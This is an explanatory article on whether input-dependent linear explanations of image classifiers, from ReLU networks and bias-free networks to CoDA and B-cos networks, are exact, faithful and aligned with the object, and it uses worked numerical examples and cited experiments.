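# Input-dependent linear explanations in image classifiers: are they faithful, and do they show the object?

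## What is an input-dependent linear explanation?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "bus" or "ostrich". Most current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A last step turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

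An explanation of one such decision is usually a heatmap, in which the colour of each pixel shows how much it counted for or against a class. These heatmaps mostly explain the logit rather than the probability. Grabska-Barwińska (2020) recounts in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* that the earliest methods worked on probabilities and had trouble with confident decisions. When a classifier is nearly certain, small changes to the picture hardly change the probability, so the explanation fades.

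Many heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, which come from applying a separate method to an ordinary network after training. The method may cover parts of the picture and record how the logit changes, or fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around that picture. Input-dependent linear explanations use the network's own arithmetic instead of a second model. For each picture, that arithmetic reduces to one linear formula, whose terms are the explanation.

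### From a linear classifier to a deep network

A linear classifier is the easiest kind to explain. It has one weight per pixel for each class, multiplies every pixel value by its weight, and adds up the products:

logit for class c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The products fully account for the score because nothing else contributes to it. Grabska-Barwińska trained such a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In a picture of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels raised the logit for "3", while in a picture of a 6, most pixels lowered the logit for "1".

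A plot of this classifier's weights shows how each pixel affects a class's score in general, and it is the same for every image. A plot of each weight multiplied by its pixel value shows how much each pixel in a particular image contributed to the score. A pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing, even if its weight is large.

Deep networks apply a non-linear step between their layers of weighted sums. This step is very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network is non-linear overall, but it is linear for any single image. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) describes the ReLU as a mask of ones and zeros that keeps a unit's value if the unit is on and sets it to zero if the unit is off. Once the image has fixed which units are on, the network only multiplies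 and adds, and these operations can be combined into a single matrix.

We can see how in a network small enough to work by hand. Its input is a picture with two pixels, x = (2, 0.5). It has two units in the first layer and one class.

- Unit 1 has weights (1, −1) and computes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This is positive, so the unit is on.
- Unit 2 has weights (−1, 2) and computes −2 + 1 = −1. The ReLU replaces this with 0, so the unit is off.
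- The output weights are 3 and 5, and the logit is 3 × 1.5 + 5 × 0 = 4.5.

Unit 2 is off, so only unit 1 affects the output. Multiplying unit 1's pixel weights by its output weight gives (3, −3), so for this picture the network computes 3x₁ − 3x₂. The first pixel contributes 6 and the second −1.5, which add up to the logit, 4.5.

If the second pixel rises to 1.5 and the first stays the same, both units are on and the coefficients become (−2, 7). The contributions are then −4 and 10.5, and the logit is 6.5. The first pixel still has the value 2, but its contribution has gone from 6 to −4. The explanation depends on the input in the sense that a different picture can have a different linear formula. Here, the formula changed when the second pixel passed 1 and unit 2 switched on. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes the general case, in which the space of possible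 inputs is divided into flat-sided regions. The linear formula stays the same within a region and changes where some unit switches on or off.

### The map, its contributions and exactness

For any number of pixels and classes the formula is

y = W(x)x

where x is the list of pixel values, y the list of logits, and W(x) a matrix with one row per class. W(x) is the linear map. A network that allows this rewriting for every input is a dynamic linear network. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, call the property dynamic linearity and attach one condition to it, that W(x) depend on nothing except the input and the network's parameters.

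The row of W(x) for one class has the same shape as the image, so it can be displayed as a picture, as *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) points out. Multiplying that row by the image pixel by pixel and summing the colour channels at each position gives the contribution map for the class. An explanation is exact if its contributions sum to the logit. Much of the literature calls such an explanation "complete".

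Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that ReLU networks have exact maps provided they contain no bias terms, which are constants added inside the network. Without them, multiplying every pixel by a positive number k also multiplies every unit's value by k, and no unit switches on or off. Hence f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the logit changes with each pixel. In a ReLU network, this gradient is the row of W(x).

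When a network has bias terms, the pixels' contributions may not add up to the logit. If unit 1 in the worked example had a bias of 1, it would output 2.5 and the logit would be 7.5. The pixels would still contribute 6 and −1.5, which sum to 4.5, and the other 3 would come from the bias. In real networks this gap can be large. Grabska-Barwińska tested ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, on a photograph of a gazelle and got a logit of 18.3. One can compute contributions from the pixels or from the activity of any later layer, and at many layers they summed to a negative number. Grabska-Barwińska then removed the biases gradually and retrained the network, recovering more than 99% of its performance. After this, the contributions summed to the new logit, 20.2, at every layer.

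Gradients are a convenient way to compute W(x), but they are correct only for some networks. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that W(x) holds the network's internal switches and scaling factors at their values for this image, whereas the gradient also includes how those factors would change with the image. ReLU switches are constant within a region, so the extra part is zero. It is generally not zero for smooth activation functions, for some normalisation layers, or for attention, the operation in transformer networks that mixes information between image patches. For example, a unit that squares its input turns 3 into 9, which can be written as a weight of 3 times the input. The gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the true output.

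In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) treat the attention weights computed for an image as fixed numbers and fold them into W(x). This choice is reasonable but not the only one possible, because more than one matrix can satisfy y = W(x)x.

### Four claims about one map

An invented example shows how easily a map can satisfy the equation. We can divide any network's logit among the pixels in proportion to their squared values. The shares sum to the logit by construction, so the map is exact. In the worked example, the shares are about 4.24 and 0.26, whereas the network's own arithmetic gave 6 and −1.5. The second pixel now appears to support the class, although the network subtracted it. For a given image, this method produces the same map for every network and class, apart from an overall scale, because it shows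 only which pixels have high values.

It therefore pays to keep apart four claims that people make for these maps:

1. The map is exact. Its contributions sum to the logit.
2. The map is faithful. It gives the reason for the decision, in the sense that it shows what the decision depends on.
3. The map falls on the object that the class names.
4. A person can understand the map.

We can check whether a map is exact by adding up its values, but faithfulness is much harder to establish. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.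 Explanations from models labelled "inherently interpretable" need the same tests as post-hoc ones, in their view, because the label is itself only a claim. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness.

Papers use the word "faithful" in different senses. *FaCT* (2025) describes the maps of B-cos networks (networks built so that their weights align with the input) as ones that "faithfully reproduce the output logits", which is the first claim, exactness. Groß and colleagues use "faithful" for explanations that reflect the computation the model performed, which is closer to the second claim. Readers therefore have to check which of the two the evidence supports.

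Anyone with an outline of the object can check whether a map falls on it, without knowing how the classifier works. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that contains a cat and a litter box. A post-hoc map may cover the cat even though the classifier relied on the litter box. By the same logic, a faithful map of that classifier would highlight the litter box and miss the cat. The faithful map fails the third claim, but it is the more useful of the two because it shows that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the picture.

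Testing the claim about understanding requires human subjects. In a user study in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), participants saw heatmaps for photographs that contained at least two different objects and had to name the class the model was focusing on. This kind of test measures whether people can read a heatmap, but not whether what they read is true of the model. Exactness does not make a heatmap readable either. When Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from ResNet-50, the best visual explanations of the network did not improve, and the paper concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

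### Three meanings of "alignment"

Researchers also use "alignment" for three things. Weight-input alignment is a small angle, or high cosine similarity, between a unit's weights and its input. Object alignment is agreement between the explanation and the features of the object named by the class. Explanatory alignment is Lobet and Chiaromonte's requirement that explanations directly construct predictions from interpretable features.

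An explanation can have high alignment in one sense without having it in the others. The invented map of squared pixel values explains nothing, yet it has perfect weight-input alignment at the level of the whole network, because its row of W(x) is a rescaled copy of the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measure something similar, the match between an image and the gradient of its winning logit, and they caution against equating it with interpretability. In an MNIST digit, for example, the empty areas have the value zero, so they add nothing to the product of image and gradient. A map may correctly mark the absence of a stroke there as important, but doing so does not raise the alignment score.

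*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) uses "aligned" in the object sense. It finds that ordinary transformer classifiers mostly have aligned maps, while vision-language models (trained to match pictures with captions) tend towards the inverted pattern. Nearly all the models tested exceed 88% accuracy. For explanatory alignment, Lobet and Chiaromonte built one network whose map directly constructs the prediction. The network classified well, but its map located the target shapes at close to chance level.

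### Why the distinctions matter

Classifiers often use the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes two well-known cases, in which one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and another recognised wolves by the snow. Accuracy figures tend not to reveal this, because the test pictures usually contain the same tags and snow as the training pictures. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), deliberately chosen backgrounds could fool models on 87.5% of images, although the paper also found that better classifiers made more effective use of the foreground. Newer models still depend on the background. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) pasted birds onto different scenes at a fixed position and size. Moving a bird from its usual type of background to the other type lowered accuracy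 in all 12 comparisons, though traces of the pasting may account for some of the drop.

A heatmap is supposed to reveal when a model relies on a shortcut, so a heatmap that sits on the object suggests that the model doesn't. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested that inference by planting shortcuts in the training pictures, such as a coloured square in the corner, and training models to keep their explanations on the object. On average, the share of the explanation on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points while accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points, so the heatmaps improved much more than the models' behaviour.

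In medicine, people hope that a misplaced heatmap will reveal a wrong diagnosis. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 303,768 decisions for each of two chest X-ray classifiers, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at two others. They scored how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and added the score to an error detector that already used the model's confidence. This never raised the detector's area under the curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by more than 0.011. For one of the two classifiers, the link between a well-placed heatmap and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another.

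## Why do the linear maps of ordinary networks not show the object?

The linear map of an ordinary classifier tends to look noisy, with some emphasis on edges, and rarely resembles the object. The classifier may rely on something else, such as the background. But a classifier that picks out its target perfectly can also have a map that doesn't match the target, even if the classifier is linear and its images have only two pixels.

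### How a pixel with no signal gets a large score

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for brain recordings. Suppose one channel picks up the brain signal of interest mixed with the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal, so the best linear classifier gives both channels equally large weights, even though the second contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

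Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, apply the same example to the explanation of image classifiers. The input has two values, which we can treat as pixels:

x = s(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

In a two-pixel example, the first pixel has the value s + d and the second has the value d. The classifier has to report the signal s, and the distractor d varies without carrying any information about s. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly, because (s + d) − d = s. But the signal lies along (1, 0), so the weights point in a different direction.

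If s = 1 and d = 2, the pixels are 3 and 2, and their contributions are 3 and −2. These sum to 1, the correct answer, so the map is exact. Yet the second pixel gets a large score without containing any signal. The scores also change with the distractor while the answer stays the same:

| Signal s | Distractor d | Pixels | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3, 2 | 3, −2 | 1 |
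| 1 | 10 | 11, 10 | 11, −10 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

In the last row, all the credit goes to the pixel with no signal. (Pixel values can be negative because most classifiers first subtract an average from the image.)

When d = 2, the signal contributes (1, 0) and the distractor contributes (2, −2). The distractor's contributions sum to zero, so the classifier gets the right answer. But they belong to different pixels, so they do not cancel on the heatmap.

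Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights, because the weights must be at right angles to the distractor to ignore it. If the distractor lay along (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), the weights would have to be (1, −0.5), even though the signal's direction had not changed.

An uninformative input can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the second helps cancel noise the two channels share. Cancelling this noise raises the correlation with the class to 0.92.

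These maps can still be faithful. When d = 2, setting the second pixel to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, so the classifier does depend on that pixel. The map describes how the classifier extracts the signal but doesn't show where the signal is.

To find the signal, we need more than the weights. Kindermans and colleagues use many inputs to measure how each pixel varies with the output:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

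If s and d vary independently, the second pixel does not vary with the output, so a = (1, 0), which is the direction of the signal. Haufe and colleagues had already proposed the equivalent correction for brain recordings. Both versions need data about how the inputs vary. Processing one image's linear map cannot supply these data, because the same weights are compatible with many different signals.

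### Distractors in deep networks

The two-pixel example does not prove that real networks behave this way. If the only disturbance were unstructured noise, equally strong in every pixel, no choice of weights could cancel it, and the smallest weights that recovered the signal would point along the signal. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the weights of a deep network mostly follow signals or mostly cancel distractors.

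Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit, they estimated which part of its input was signal and subtracted that part. They then measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's output, which it should do poorly if the estimate is good.

Using the weights as the signal's direction worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than a random direction. Directions learned from data did much better in every layer, which suggests that the weights in VGG-16 do a lot of cancelling.

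A second experiment tested whole heatmaps. It divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest. If the heatmap is good, the classifier's confidence should fall quickly. PatternAttribution did best by a large margin. This method, from the same paper, learns separate signal directions for when a unit is on and when it is off. Input times gradient, which gives the contributions of the linear map in a ReLU network, did much worse.

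The two-pixel example illustrates a real difficulty, but the simple covariance correction that solves the example perfectly does not work well in a deep network, where it beat only a random ordering of the patches.

### The part of the logit that no pixel accounts for

Most ordinary networks also have bias terms, so the full formula for their logits is

y = W(x)x + b(x)

where b(x) is the part that the pixels' contributions leave out. It varies from image to image, because a bias affects the output only when its unit is on.

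Srinivas and Fleuret write the missing part as a sum with one term per bias, where each bias is multiplied by the rate at which the logit changes with it. They also count constants that programmers don't label as biases, such as those added by batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale a network's activity using averages from training. They found that these hidden biases were often much larger than the labelled ones in practical networks.

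They also prove that, for networks with biases, no single heatmap can both determine the logit when combined with the image and stay the same as long as the network's linear formula does. People generally want both properties. A linear formula for D pixels has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, while a heatmap has only D. Different formulas must therefore share a heatmap, so the logit cannot be worked out from the heatmap and the image.

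Integrated Gradients, a popular post-hoc method, has the first property but not the second. The method, defined in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It averages each pixel's gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel. The results sum to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's.

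Srinivas and Fleuret show how Integrated Gradients can mislead, using a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (4, 4), Integrated Gradients gives 10 for the first input and 6 for the second. At (1.5, 1.5), it gives 2.5 and 3.5, so the second input appears more important, even though the formula 3x₁ + x₂ applies at both points. The ranking changes because a larger share of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region with the other formula.

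Srinivas and Fleuret's own heatmap, FullGrad, includes the biases. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so the effect of each bias can be plotted as a map. FullGrad adds these maps to the map of pixel contributions. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes an extension, FullGrad+, that also adds the input-times-gradient map of every layer.

FullGrad's heatmaps looked sharper and stayed closer to the object than those of the other methods tested. They also did better in a deletion test. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels each method ranked least important, VGG-16's output changed least with FullGrad.

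FullGrad's full list of terms is exact, but its heatmaps only summarize it approximately. They don't sum to the logit, because FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each map before adding them up, and it omits the biases of layers that have no spatial layout. In a task of turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, the usual version of FullGrad did poorly, and a version that kept the signs did much better. However, the signed version did worse on the main deletion tests.

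### Networks without bias terms

The other option is to remove the biases. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that in a bias-free ReLU network, input times gradient equals Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. Brightening or dimming the whole image switches no unit on or off in such a network, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the image. The average gradient along that line, which Integrated Gradients uses, therefore equals the gradient at the image.

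In the small network from the previous section, unit 2 computes −1 for the picture (2, 0.5), so it is off, and the contributions of 6 and −1.5 add up to a logit of 4.5. If we give unit 2 a bias of 0.5, it computes −0.5 and stays off, so neither the logit nor the linear map changes.

But unit 2 is on for the first half of the path from zero, where the gradient is (−2, 7). In the second half it is off, and the gradient is (3, −3). The average is (0.5, 2), so Integrated Gradients gives contributions of 1 and 1. Two respected methods therefore give contributions that differ in size and sign because of a unit that is off for this picture.

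In full-sized networks, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients disagree by a large amount. Hesse and colleagues trained three classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. Accuracy is the share of images whose correct class was among the five highest logits, and the gap is the average relative difference between the two methods.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
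|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases thus lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points and made the two explanations practically identical. The small remaining gaps come from the numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients. Hesse and colleagues caution that a network without biases always outputs zero for an all-zero input, and that pixels with values near zero generally get low scores, which can be misleading if those pixels matter.

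Removing a network's biases does not stop its map from giving large scores to distractors. The two-pixel classifier has no bias, and its map still gives a large score to a pixel without signal. In Hesse and colleagues' own example, a bias-free AlexNet classified a photograph as "reflex camera", and its map had high scores in the background.

They take this as a sign that predictions can depend on parts of the image that seem irrelevant to the class. That may well be right, but the map would look the same if the network were using the background to cancel something that also affects the camera's pixels, as in the distractor example.

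### Large gradients and informative pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that matter most. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. In a ReLU network, this amounts to ranking the weights in W(x) without multiplying them by the image. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

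1. Train a classifier and compute the gradient of the winning logit for every image.
2. Make two copies of the dataset. In one, keep only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients, and in the other, only the k% with the smallest. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy and measure its accuracy.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive score means the pixels with large gradients were more useful for recognising the class. A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining is needed because an existing classifier has never seen images full of blank pixels and may fail on them for that reason alone.

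The results for ordinary training were mixed on simple datasets and poor on photographs. A small network trained on house numbers had positive scores. A similar network trained on pictures of clothing mostly did no better than a random ranking. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative whenever k was below 40%, which means that the pixels these networks' gradients ranked lowest were more informative than those ranked highest.

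Adversarially trained networks did much better. They are trained on images with small changes chosen to make the classifier fail, so that it learns to resist them. Their scores were positive on all four datasets for every k below 100%. With three other network designs at k = 20%, ordinarily trained networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarially trained ones scored roughly 15. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images.

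DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original one, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Srinivas and Fleuret, who used an earlier form of the test, point out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. This could inflate the scores of adversarially trained networks, because their gradients tend to follow the shape of the object and the pattern of blank pixels may therefore reveal the class.

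Ignoring the sign may also make ordinary networks look worse than they are. When Shah and colleagues took signs into account, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored better than before at low values of k, though still below the adversarially trained ones. (Their appendix is inconsistent about whether signed gradients pass the test overall.)

### A block that carries no information

With real photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a classifier uses. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the answer is known. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern and so gives no information about the class.

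Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so they were relying on the digit. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The digit is in the top block in half of the images and in the bottom block in the other half, so the network has to be sensitive to strokes in both places. The gradient measures how the logits would change if a pixel changed. Drawing part of a digit in the null block could change them, so the gradient is large there even though nothing in the block influenced this decision.

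To check the explanation, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on this version highlighted the digit and little of the null block.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting, a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each input is divided into several blocks, and the signal can appear in any block in the first half. A classifier that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin can have equally large gradients in all of those blocks, including those without the signal in the current input. Its gradients are zero in the blocks that never contain a signal.

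Multiplying by the image solves this in the simplest version of that setting, where every position without the signal is zero and so contributes nothing. But the null block in BlockMNIST contains visible lines, and photographs have few pixels that are exactly zero.

Shah and colleagues found leakage in all five other explanation methods they tried on ordinary networks, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit back through the network layer by layer. On some images, LRP highlighted only the null block. Hesse and colleagues note that in ReLU networks, the basic form of LRP is the same as input times gradient. None of the five methods showed leakage on the adversarially trained networks.

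This failure is more serious than the one in the two-pixel example. There, changing the pixel without signal changed the output, so its score reflected something the classifier used. In BlockMNIST, the heatmaps highlight a block even though blanking it out barely changes the predictions. Someone who saw only the heatmap would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network relied on the square pattern.

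### Can a different backward pass show the object?

Satkiewicz and colleagues take the contrary view that ordinary networks already contain readable features and that the gradient obscures them. Their method, the soft pullback, seems to be a later version of what became known in 2025 as "excitation pullbacks".

Software computes a gradient by working backwards through the network from the logit to the pixels. At each ReLU, it passes the result on if the unit was on and blocks it if the unit was off. It therefore treats a unit just below its threshold like one far below it, and a tiny change in the image can make part of the explanation appear or vanish. The soft pullback replaces this on-off switch with a gradual one, but only on the way back, so the network's predictions stay the same.

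In the small network without biases, the setting that Satkiewicz and colleagues use gives unit 1 a factor of about 0.99 instead of 1, and unit 2 a factor of about 0.05 instead of 0. The contributions change from 6 and −1.5 to about 5.5 and −1.25. They now add up to 4.2, while the logit is still 4.5, so the explanation is no longer exact. The method's implementation also does not model the contributions of bias terms.

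Repeating the process for a few steps produces the most striking pictures. Each step adds the softened map to the image and computes a new map. The explanation is the total change in the image. For the class "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostriches. Using ordinary gradients instead mostly produces noise.

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared their maps with gradient-based ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks and five measures. The pullback versions were better in 46 of 60 comparisons, worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. One measure, Focus, is how much of the explanation for a mosaic of several photographs falls on those of the right class. For ResNet-50, Focus rose from 0.634 with the plain gradient to 0.746 with a single soft pullback.

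Gradients often scored better than the repeated procedure on a sixth measure, which is meant to check that explanations of different classes differ. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is partly because related classes share visual features.

An early objection to excitation pullbacks was that convincing heatmaps have misled researchers before. Guided backpropagation is a close precedent, since it also changes how the backward pass treats ReLUs and produces crisp pictures. Shah and colleagues recount that its heatmaps stayed much the same when researchers randomised the network or its training labels, so the pictures could not have shown what the network had learned. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients also failed such checks, while the plain gradient passed.

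The reply to this objection was a theoretical argument that a ReLU network approximates a simpler model, which is linear in a fixed set of features, and that the softened backward pass recovers that model's decision boundary. The 46 improvements are a better answer than the pictures alone, because measures such as Focus do not depend on how convincing a map looks. But the method's developers reported these improvements themselves, and a higher Focus score only means that more of the map falls on the right photograph.

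The ostrich pictures also raise the same question as BlockMNIST. A beak that appears where there was none is useful for showing which features raise the network's ostrich score, but it does not show what the network detected in the photograph. Softening the switches does not help with distractors either. The two-pixel classifier has no switches, so its soft pullback is still (1, −1).

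## How can a network be built so that its linear maps align with the input?

If an ordinary network's weights mostly cancel distractors, computing the map differently cannot make those weights resemble the object. The alternative is to design the network so that a unit gives a large output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training should then favour weights that resemble the patterns they detect.

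### Units that compute their own weights

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) built such a network, the CoDA network, in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*. An ordinary unit applies the same weights to every input. A dynamic alignment unit, the building block of a CoDA network, computes its weights from the input x and then applies them to that same input:

w(x) = g(Mx + b)

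output = w(x)·x

Training sets the matrix M and the vector b. The function g rescales the result so that the length of the weights never exceeds 1. The explanation remains exact because b only helps to determine the weights, and the output is still the weights times the input, with no added constant.

The output equals the length of the weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. Neither the cosine nor the length of the weights can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed the length of the input. It can equal that length only if the weights point in exactly the same direction as the input.

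A unit that could copy any input into its weights would always reach this limit, so it would detect nothing. The matrix M prevents this because its low rank lets Mx vary in only a few directions. Training has to use those directions for patterns that occur often. Böhle and colleagues demonstrated this by training a rank-3 unit to give large outputs for 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. After training, the three main directions of its matrix (the eigenvectors) showed the digits without the noise.

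They then trained one unit per class to classify noisy digits. The background noise did not appear in the weights, since it carried no information about the class. One 3 had an overlong stroke at the top, and the classifier labelled it a 5. The weights for "3" followed the shape of the digit but were negative along that stroke, so the explanation showed that the stroke had counted against the right answer.

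A CoDA network stacks several layers of these units. According to *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021), a longer paper on the same networks, they inherit their two main properties from the units: the whole network is still linear for each image, and increasing the last layer's output requires larger outputs from the units before it. On CIFAR-10, the smaller CoDA networks reached between 92.6% and 93.8% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-56 (93.6%). But they took much longer to train than ordinary networks, and Böhle and colleagues had results for only 100 of ImageNet's classes, with 76.5% accuracy.

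### The B-cos unit

A year later, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) proposed a simpler unit in *B-cos Networks*. It has fixed weights, like an ordinary unit, and can replace the ordinary units in existing designs. An ordinary unit without a bias computes

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. The B-cos unit makes two changes. It rescales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the output by a power of the cosine:

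B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Since ŵ·x equals ‖x‖ times the cosine, the size of the output is ‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B. The output is negative if the weights point away from the input. Its size is at most ‖x‖, and it reaches ‖x‖ only if the weights point in exactly the same direction as the input or the opposite direction.

The designer chooses the exponent B. Suppose the input is x = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the unit's weights are (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0.6.

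- At B = 1, the output is 0.6, the same as for a linear unit.
- At B = 2, it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- At B = 2.5, it is 0.6 × 0.6^1.5, or about 0.28.

A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) would output 1 in all three cases. Raising B therefore doesn't change the output of a perfectly aligned unit, but it shrinks the output of every other unit, more so when the alignment is worse.

A B-cos unit is non-linear when B is above 1, so a network of these units can work without ReLUs. Böhle and colleagues found that Liu and colleagues had already tested an equivalent unit with B = 2 in *Decoupled Networks* (2018), to improve performance rather than explanations.

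### From units to one map

For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number, and we can count it as part of the weights. The unit in the example then has the weights 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0) at B = 2, and these give 0.36 when applied to x. (As with attention weights, this is a choice.) Each layer becomes a matrix whose rows are the rescaled weights of its units, and multiplying these matrices gives the map for the whole network:

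W(x) = W̃_L · … · W̃₂ · W̃₁

Keeping x = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, we now use a network with two layers. The first layer has two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines with x are 0.6 and 0.8, so they output 0.36 and 0.64. The second layer has one unit, for the class, with weights (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these weights and the unit's input, (0.36, 0.64), is about 0.99, and the logit is about 0.72.

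The rescaled weights are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8) in the first layer and about (0.59, 0.79) in the second. Their product is about (0.36, 0.63), which is the class's row of W(x). The two pixels contribute 0.21 and 0.51, which sum to the logit.

The linear maps of B-cos networks and of ReLU networks without biases are both exact. According to Groß and colleagues, they differ in what a high output indicates about the weights. A B-cos unit needs good alignment to produce a high output, so a high output indicates that its weights resemble the input. This doesn't generally hold in a ReLU network, because a unit with a long weight vector can produce a high output even if the vector points in quite a different direction from the input.

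### Why training should align the weights

Böhle and colleagues argue in four steps that training will align the map of a B-cos network with the patterns that matter for the class:

1. A unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if the weights align with the input.
2. For each image, the logits therefore have a limit too, and a logit reaches it only if every unit reaches its own.
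3. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss. This loss turns each logit into a separate probability for its class, and it falls as the logit of the correct class rises and those of the other classes fall.
4. To raise the correct logits across many images, the weights in every layer have to align with patterns specific to each class.

The two limits follow mathematically from the formula, and the third step is a property of the loss. The last step is an expectation about the result of training. Böhle and colleagues likewise write that the maps "can be expected to align with relevant input patterns".

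Useful networks stay well below the limit, where the proof doesn't determine how the weights are arranged. In the two-layer example, raising the logit from 0.72 to its limit of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) would require both first-layer units to lie along (0.6, 0.8). The network could then no longer tell apart two images that differ only in other directions. A classifier for many kinds of image needs units that detect different things, so for any one image some of them will be poorly aligned.

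Böhle and colleagues noticed that once a CoDA network classifies well and its outputs are large, the loss is nearly zero and training does little more to improve alignment. They therefore divided the logits by a constant, T, so that the network needed larger outputs to reach the same confidence. Raising T from 10 to 1,000 improved the maps' localisation scores but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 93.2%. B-cos networks use a similar constant, and raising B further encourages alignment because it reduces the output of badly aligned units.

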